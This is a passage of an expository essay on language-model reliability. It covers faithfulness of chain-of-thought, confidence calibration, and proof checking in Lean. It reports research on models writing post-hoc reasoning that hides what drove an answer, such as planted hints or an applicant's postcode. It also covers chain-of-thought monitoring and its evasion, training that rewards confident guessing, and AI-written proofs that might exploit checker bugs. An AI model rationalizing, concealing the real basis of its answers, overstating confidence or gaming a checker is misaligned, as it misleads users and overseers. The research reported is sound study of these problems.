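Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that exist before the first word of reasoning. They gave yes-or-no questions to five ordinary models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. They recorded the activity in one layer of the network just before the reasoning began, as a list of numbers, and calculated

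w = (average activity before "yes" answers) − (average activity before "no" answers)

The more closely the activity for a new question points in the direction of w, the more likely the model should be to answer "yes". The researchers tested this by measuring how often a random "yes" case scored higher than a random "no" case, which would happen half the time by chance. For questions about anachronisms and acceptable social behavior, the "yes" case scored higher at least 98 percent of the time in every model. For logical deduction, the figure was only 69 to 88 percent. Writing out the reasoning also generally helped most on logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent.

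The researchers then added multiples of w to the network's activity while it wrote. This flipped more answers than equally large changes in random directions. In one case, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and reached the opposite of its original, correct answer. In others, it stated true premises and gave an answer that did not follow from them. These are examples of reasoning written to fit an answer. However, the researchers altered the activity throughout the writing, so the experiment doesn't show that the network's state before writing had already determined the answer. The same intervention rarely flipped the answers of a reasoning model.

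Written reasoning can also change an answer the model had already reached. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with three dots, at most 20 percent of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the text to answer. But when the researchers replaced it with misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

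*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used probes to study how planted hints affect the answers of Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, keeping only chains of thought that did not mention the hint. Before the model had written anything, a probe could partly predict whether the hint would change its answer. Given one case where the hint changed the answer and one where it did not, the probe ranked the first higher 65 to 82 percent of the time. Chance would be 50 percent, so the prediction was informative, but the reasoning may still affect many answers. In one test with Qwen, a probe's accuracy at identifying the hinted option was 99 percent at the beginning of the chain of thought, fell to little better than chance in the middle, and rose to 95 percent at the end. The hint seems to have become active again as the model approached its answer, although the text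 never mentioned it.

### What happens after a planted mistake?

A more direct test is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic. They cut its reasoning short, inserted mistakes or replaced the text with filler, and treated an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning merely justified the answer after the fact. The results varied widely between tasks. Answers depended most on the written reasoning in AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and LogiQA, a set of logic questions. The researchers suggest that the model may have relied on its reasoning for these tasks because it had trouble answering without it.

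An unchanged answer is ambiguous, however. Suppose a tester inserts into the loan model's reasoning the false statement that a third of 3,000 is 800, which makes the repayment of 900 look too high. One model corrects the figure to 1,000 and approves the loan. This model is robust, and its decision follows from the corrected text. Another model leaves the 800 uncorrected and still approves the loan. Its decision is also right, but something other than the written reasoning produced it, so the text is unfaithful. A third model refuses the loan. Its answer depends on the text, as faithfulness requires, but is wrong. Counting correct answers can't distinguish the first model from the second, so the tester has to read what each model writes after the inserted error.

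Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how often models still answer correctly after such mistakes. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a GSM8K problem and had them finish it. In one experiment, a program changed the result of one equation. The table shows percent accuracy on 100 problems for seven of the models.

| Model | Correct first steps | First steps with an arithmetic error |
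|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 points, while the larger ones lost little or nothing. In one problem, a boy has 14 buttons, gets 42 more and gives away half of the total. The altered solution gave 42 + 14 as 54. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28, so its answer followed from the text it had been given. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the wrong number, called it a typo and recalculated. Mistral Large wrote that it would correct any mistakes and then used the right number, but never identified the wrong one. Its text shows that it recalculated, but not whether it had found the error.

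By contrast, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) found that reasoning models mostly recover from changes to their chain of thought. The researchers tested nine open models with up to 32 billion weights on 600 competition mathematics problems, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They stopped each model's chain of thought at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and changed it. Some changes added a wrong step or an invented fact, while others added random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times, and counted as robust if at least five attempts reached the correct answer. Most models came close to a perfect score after most of the changes. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

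The kind of model explains part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B lost 35 points in the first study. In one of the second study's tests, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, counted as robust on 94 percent of problems. The problem sets differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that training a model to reason at length helps it recover, even at the same size. Size helps too, since the large models in the first study did well.

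The methods also differ. Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied a partial solution with the question, and a model may reasonably treat what a user supplies as correct. A school problem also leaves only a step or two in which to notice the error, whereas a long chain of thought leaves many. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had already solved, so their results don't show how well models recover on problems at the limit of their ability.

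Reasoning models are probably less affected when another model wrote the first steps. Their robustness depended far more on which model finished the reasoning than on which one started it. When R1-Distill-Llama-8B continued reasoning that the 1.5-billion-weight model had begun, it was still robust on 91 percent of problems, and QwQ-32B managed 97 percent with the same beginnings. The 1.5-billion-weight model reached only 67 percent, even when QwQ-32B had written the beginning.

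The texts suggest that in most of these recoveries the model corrected the mistake rather than ignoring it. After the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original problem. In unaltered reasoning, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt. The share rose sharply after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences.

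The most consistently harmful change was having another language model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which kept the content but removed many of the hesitant phrases. The reasoning models then continued in the more assertive style, expressing doubt in only about 8 percent of sentences, and got more answers wrong. They were therefore brittle to rewording that preserved the meaning of their reasoning, though most scores remained high. The loss of doubt is probably only part of the explanation. On logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after a disruption raised robustness by 20.5 points when the researchers had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought early on, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

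Recovery can also lengthen the reasoning. A wrong step made QwQ-32B's reasoning 16 percent longer on average, and an irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph made it 167 percent longer. The final score doesn't reflect this extra length, but it matters because longer reasoning tends to go with less consistent answers.

### When a model needs its own text

Researchers who want to monitor models by reading their reasoning reply that unfaithful text can still be informative, as METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025. Young's results partly support this. In them, 88 percent of the chains of thought contained a word related to the hint, which can alert a reader to a possible influence even if the text never states that the hint decided the answer.

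The case for reading the written reasoning is stronger on hard problems. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to solve a problem with many successive steps unless it works from written intermediate results. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need their chain of thought. The results for DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA, for the small models on logical deduction and for Anthropic's early model on AQuA all fit this view. If it is right, the reasoning is most informative on some of the questions where users especially need help.

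But a harder problem makes the model rely on its written reasoning only if it can solve the problem by writing out the steps. Computing the cosine was hard for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model made up a step to fit the suggested answer. Written reasoning may therefore be fabricated when a question is beyond the model's ability, as well as unnecessary when the question is easy for it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a direct reply to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. One of its tests takes reasoning that failed a hint test and replaces it with three dots. If the answer changes, the test counts the original reasoning as faithful, because the answer depended on it. This is a fair objection to treating an unmentioned hint as proof that the text had no effect on the answer. But the loan model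 that writes about a secure job because of the applicant's postcode would pass this test, and the applicant would still not know the real reason for the decision.

A correct answer doesn't settle the matter either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, proposed a measure that covers the whole chain of thought. They work out which earlier steps logically support each new step, then estimate how much the model's prediction of that step depends on the supporting steps and how much on the rest of the earlier text:

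unfaithful share = (dependence on other earlier text) / (total dependence on earlier text)

On mathematics problems and questions that require several facts, answers with a higher unfaithful share tended to be more uncertain but were not consistently more likely to be wrong. The measure holds the question fixed, so it would not detect a postcode in the application directly influencing the decision.

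## Do confident answers deserve their confidence?

Most people who ask a chatbot a question see only one answer. With a trustworthy statement of confidence, they would know which answers to check and which to rely on.

### Three things called confidence

Suppose the loan model is about to write either "approve" or "refuse" and gives "approve" a probability of 62 percent. Most users never see this number, which is called the token probability. If the applicant asks how sure the model is, it may write "95 percent", which is a stated percentage. It may also write "You clearly qualify", which sounds assured but contains no number. The token probability, the stated percentage and the tone need not match, because the model generates "95" like any other text and no part of the program copies the 62 percent into the sentence.

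Token probability measures how likely a model is to write a piece of text, which can differ from how likely the text is to be true. If a model splits its probability evenly between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", each gets only 50 percent, although both give the same answer. After a long chain of thought that has already settled on "refuse", the model will usually write "refuse" with a probability close to 100 percent, however weak the reasoning was. Image classifiers can also give high probabilities without good reason, as when AlexNet assigned probabilities above 99 percent to object labels for patterns that showed no object.

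Tone can be an even poorer guide to accuracy. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how decisive the steps in a chain of thought sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small reasoning model, got 76 percent of a set of legal questions right but only 6 percent of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, yet its average decisiveness was nearly the same on both, at 0.67 and 0.68. The larger QwQ-32B sounded somewhat less decisive on the expert questions, where it averaged 0.55 and was right 11 percent of the time, than on olympiad problems, where it averaged 0.75 and was right 87 percent of the time. These ratings cover only the chain of thought, so the tone of the final answers may have been different.

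### Calibration, the Brier score and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, for example, 70 percent should be correct. Nobody can check this on a single answer, so testers group answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

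The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasts, gives every answer a penalty:

(c − z)²

The penalty for each answer is (c − z)², where c is the model's confidence, from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. At 90 percent confidence, the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a right answer and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for a wrong one. The model's score is its average penalty, so lower is better.

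A model minimizes its average squared-error penalty by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 90 percent, stating 90 percent gives an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Stating 100 percent would give 0.10, and stating 70 percent would give 0.13.

A third measure, AUROC, concerns only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5.

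*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. If it is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its users can't tell which answers to check. Conversely, a model that states 99 percent for every right answer and 98 percent for every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly, even though every answer it gives at 98 percent is wrong.

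Older language models were poor at giving their right answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, 12 models stated an average confidence of 76.1 percent when they were right and 74.4 percent when they were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average confidence of 70 percent was close to its accuracy of 74 percent, but its confidence differed by only three points between right and wrong answers. GPT-3.5 was slightly more confident when it was wrong.

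Token probabilities predicted whether an answer was correct better than stated percentages did in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which used 2,487 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. The advantage was small for GPT-4o, whose Brier score (lower is better) was 0.09 with token probabilities and 0.10 with stated percentages. Smaller models did much worse with either method, and all of the models tested are now old.

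### Why training favors a confident guess

In the first stage of training, learning to predict text encourages a model to give calibrated token probabilities. If it gave 90 percent to continuations that occur only 70 percent of the time, lowering that figure would reduce its loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning.

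A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from patterns in its training data, so if it has to complete "was born on", it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of this situation, that a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most tests discourage that.

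Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being right. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", guessing earns p points on average. That is more than zero even for a wild guess. If each error costs L points, guessing earns

p − (1 − p)·L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). The table shows the average score for a guess. "I don't know" scores 0 in every column.

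| Chance of being right | No penalty | Errors cost 1 point | Errors cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. If it loses three points, the threshold is 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

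A follow-up in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example in which such scoring favors the model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each right answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini −5.

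GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have answered incorrectly. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered nearly every question. The share of questions it answered correctly rose to 21.8 percent, and the share it answered incorrectly rose to 76.7 percent. The additional answers were therefore right only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the answers it had given without that instruction.

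Telling models that errors will be penalized does not by itself prevent overconfidence. The researchers also gave the questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points for each error. All four scored below zero under both penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Three of the four researchers behind the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and they place much of the responsibility on the people who design tests. But a company also decides what to reward in its own training. The experiments varied the prompts and the scoring but not the training, so they don't show how much of the overconfidence comes from accuracy tests. Human ratings probably also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model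 trained on their ratings can get more reward by sounding sure.

Developers can instead reward calibration directly, for example by giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. Wang and colleagues found, however, that before such training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models gave a confidence below 50 percent in fewer than 5 percent of their answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that a model already produces, so a model that hardly ever gives a confidence of 30 percent is hardly ever rewarded for giving it when it is appropriate. The training reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error but did not improve its ranking of answers by confidence. Afterwards, its accuracy was 39 percent lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 percent lower. When the researchers first trained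 the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence, both calibration and ranking improved.

### Fifteen models and one human tester

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested the confidence percentages that 15 commercial models gave for their answers. The 200 multiple-choice questions are private, so they could not have been in the models' training data. They cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that would hardly be available to a model, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each model answered every question three times and stated the probability that it was right. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

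Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25 percent confidence gets an average Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.1875. The researchers use this as a baseline, and five of the 15 models did worse. The baseline is harder to beat than it seems, however, because the Brier score only slightly penalizes someone who is nearly always wrong and says so. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent confidence scores 0.24, which is worse than the baseline.

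A fairer comparison is the score each model would have got if its confidence had always equaled its overall accuracy. For a model with accuracy a, that score is a·(1 − a). The last column of the table gives this score for the top three models, the human tester and the five models below the random baseline.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
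| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 did slightly worse than the random baseline, but its percentages still carried some information about which answers were right. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than it would have by giving the same percentage for every answer. Nearly all of its percentages were close to 25 or between 80 and 100.

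The two best models matched the volunteer's Brier score partly because they got more answers right. The volunteer's percentages reduced the score in the last column by about half, compared with reductions of 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The volunteer also had the lowest calibration error. Results from one person don't support a claim about people in general, and all three companies have since released stronger models.

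### Forecasts on open conjectures

Mathematicians who want to use a model on unsolved problems need to know which problems are worth giving it. To test whether a model can predict this, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved spaces. Half had to be obscure and half moderately well known, and the model had to give itself at least a 50 percent chance of settling each one. On August 12, 2026, it forecast its chance of success on each conjecture, and the same family of models then worked on them until September 1. The researchers excluded eight conjectures that were already solved when the forecasts were made and five with defective wording, which left 87.

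The model settled nine of them, with proofs in Lean. Its average forecast was 61.7 percent, which would have meant about 54 successes.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50 percent every time or the roughly 0.09 from stating 10 percent every time. Yet they ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714, because AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Dividing every forecast by six would keep that order and lower the average to about 10 percent, almost exactly the real success rate.

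The ranking could save effort, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems for which it had forecast at least a 75 percent chance of success, and only 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The successes were also not all independent, since one line of argument settled two related problems and another settled three.

According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model's confident forecasts repeatedly came from treating a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as a full proof. For example, the model reduced the problem with the 90 percent forecast to a set of inequalities that it then could not prove.

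Part of the gap also arises because the model chose the problems itself. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving each of 1,000 problems. It rates 900 of them correctly but wrongly gives the other 100 a 60 percent chance. A list of problems rated above 50 percent will contain only the 100 mistakes. A mathematician who asks a model for promising problems gets a list selected in the same way, so the finding matters in practice. But it does not show how overconfident the model would be about problems that somebody else picked.

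### Comparing repeated answers

A tester can also measure how much a model's answers vary, without relying on what it states about itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all wrong. Researchers call this confabulation. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes it as a model lacking the knowledge and giving answers that are arbitrary or that contradict one another from one attempt to the next.

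Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns this into a number. A program asks the same question several times with random sampling, then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one. If the groups contain shares p₁, p₂ and so on of the answers, then

semantic entropy = −[p₁·ln(p₁) + p₂·ln(p₂) + …]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. A split of eight to two gives 0.50, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different birthdays give 2.30. Grouping by meaning removes the problem that different wordings cause for token probabilities.

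Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten has an entropy of 0, the same as one that always names Canberra.

The Nature study makes it possible to estimate how common such errors are. The researchers had each of the four models answer every SimpleQA question twice and withhold its response if the two answers conflicted. The published scores imply that this check reduced GPT-5's errors from 44 to 14 percent of all questions and its right answers from 49 to 42 percent. About a third of the errors remained for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5.

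A smaller study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), found a similar share. It compared each answer to 100 trivia questions with three further attempts. One model repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts, and the other repeated two of its eight. Asking the models for their confidence as a percentage separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement between attempts did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. Three attempts give only a crude measure of agreement, so more attempts might have narrowed the difference.

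Those percentages were also somewhat brittle. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For users who accept only answers with at least 80 percent confidence, the new wording would have changed whether they accepted the answer in 4 to 9 percent of cases.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question may become less useful for detecting errors as models improve. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on DeepMind's elementary prompts were consistent, so asking again would have exposed very few of them.

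### What trained confidence measures

It may be possible to train a model to recognize its consistent errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026). The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the researchers tested each model on topics that were not in its training set. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04, or practically nothing. After training, their new predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

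The researchers then examined what these predictions followed. For each question they compared two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency is

1 − H / ln(M)

where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities and M is the number of options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. For a model that usually gets things right, the two quantities rise and fall together. They separate when it is firmly wrong. If a model gives 95 percent to a wrong option and divides the rest equally among the other three, its accuracy is below 0.02 but its consistency is 0.82.

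On new medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was often high on questions it almost always got wrong, and never fell below 25 percent, the success rate of random guessing. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). When the researchers tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence again followed consistency. In general, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency.

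Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from experience how well it does on familiar kinds of question, but on unfamiliar ones it can judge only by how strongly it favors its own answer. It may favor a false answer learned from many web pages as strongly as a true one. The evidence is correlational and comes from models with only a few billion weights, which answered without a chain of thought, so larger reasoning models may do better. If the result also holds for them, the confidence percentages that models are trained to state will, like semantic entropy, miss such errors on unfamiliar topics, where users most need a warning.

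### What readers believe

Most readers don't see a token probability or a percentage, so they have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. They had 301 people in the United States read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 generated the explanations for difficult multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o generated those for trivia questions.

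In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Their estimates were also worse than the models' token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When UC Irvine (2025) announced the published version in January, Steyvers described a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

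In the second experiment, the researchers showed another 179 participants explanations that opened with wording expressing low, medium or high confidence and came in one of three lengths. Readers' trust changed with the wording. It also rose with length, even when longer explanations were no more likely to accompany right answers. When the researchers considered only explanations whose wording matched the model's token probability, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better.

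The study's design probably made readers look somewhat more trusting than they are. The researchers chose questions from all levels of token probability, including many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 percent of the time. Participants could not know this, and most lacked the expertise to check the multiple-choice answers. People who ask a chatbot about medicine or law are often in the same position, but experts, such as the admissions officers who saw a model's score for each applicant, are not.

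*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* cites an experiment by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming in which people attributed more confidence to an AI system than to a person who gave the same response. A hedge that conveys enough doubt when a person uses it may therefore be too weak when a chatbot does.

Matching an explanation's wording to the token probability can also mislead readers. If a model assigns 95 percent probability to a wrong answer, the adjusted explanation will open by expressing high confidence, and readers who have learned to rely on such wording will have less reason to check the answer.

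## How can unreliable models produce correct proofs and working programs?

In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had looked for one this fast for decades. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas. Yet the same model fails a few of DeepMind's elementary prompts almost every time.

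Part of the explanation is that Khanna and colleagues carefully verified the ideas before publishing them. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses factoring as an example because online encryption relies on this gap.

### Many attempts and one checker

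If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem on each of 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. A perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, can pick out a correct attempt if there is one. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the 20 at random has only a 10 percent chance of being right.

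The method depends on a model's answers varying between runs. Suppose another model always solves the same one problem in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is also 10 percent, but it solves no more problems with 20 attempts at each than with one.

The checker also has to be more accurate when the problem is harder. A checker might accept every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model succeeds in 10 percent of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts all 100 right answers and 9 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 92 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts that one right answer and about ten wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are right.

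Checking each step saves far more work than checking only finished answers. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 1,024 (2¹⁰) tries on average, so the model writes about 10,000 steps to get one correct proof. If a checker tests each step as soon as the model writes it, the model needs an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all. Checking each step can therefore keep small error rates from ruining a long proof the way they ruin a long Tower of Hanoi solution that nobody checks along the way. But a valid step may not help finish the proof, and the model still has to choose which steps to try.

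### When the only check is a vote

For questions without a checker, a common substitute is majority voting, also known as self-consistency. A program asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer. On a question with two options, if the model picks the right one with probability p and the votes are independent, the chance that at least three of five votes are right is

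10·p³·(1 − p)² + 5·p⁴·(1 − p) + p⁵

The table gives the result for two values of p, along with the chance that a majority of 101 votes is right.

| Single answer | Majority of 5 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 32% | 2% |

Voting strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. It makes answers more consistent on questions the model usually gets right, but makes the wrong answer more likely on questions it usually gets wrong. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it is the most common. For example, if a model gives the correct birthday in 30 percent of its runs and a different wrong date in each of the others, the correct date will win a large vote.

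In 2025 DeepSeek reported that taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the AIME 2024 score of R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, from 71.0 to 86.7 percent, or 26 of the 30 problems. The model's most common answer to the other four was wrong, so sampling more answers would probably not have helped.

Voting between different models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 97 percent of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90 percent of the time when they share every error. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that their errors overlap a great deal. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options,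 they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The models in DeepMind's test also tended to fail the same prompts.

Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct a mistake, but the same network that made the mistake has to detect it. Higher reasoning effort did little to reduce Gemini 4 Carbon's errors on images, for example. Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In 2025, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details, and Claude models did worse the longer they reasoned.

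### How Lean checks a proof

Lean checks answers much more strictly than a vote does. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct, according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A Lean file contains a statement in a formal language and a proof of that statement.

The claim that the sum of two even numbers is even can be stated formally: if a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k, then a + b = 2m for some whole number m. The proof has to supply m, which is j + k, and cite a rule that makes 2j + 2k equal to 2(j + k). Lean's kernel, the part of the program that does the final check, tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. If a model supplied j × k for m, the kernel would reject the proof, however persuasive the accompanying explanation.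 The check doesn't depend on how the model found the proof, so the model can make many wrong guesses before a correct one.

A Lean proof must also include steps that mathematicians skip on paper. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a textbook argument that needs nᵏ·2⁻ⁿ to be less than 1. This holds for large n, but with k = 2 and n = 3 the value is 9/8. In Lean, somebody has to prove such cases separately.

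A Lean file can still mislead a careless reader, because Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and a theorem may depend on such a gap elsewhere in the code. A command that lists a theorem's assumptions exposes these gaps. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones, because the code might exploit a bug or change the meaning of the notation, and it recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone the user trusts writes the statement in a separate file, and comparator checks that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and uses only permitted assumptions. It can also run several independently written kernels, so a false proof would have to exploit a bug in all of them.

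### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

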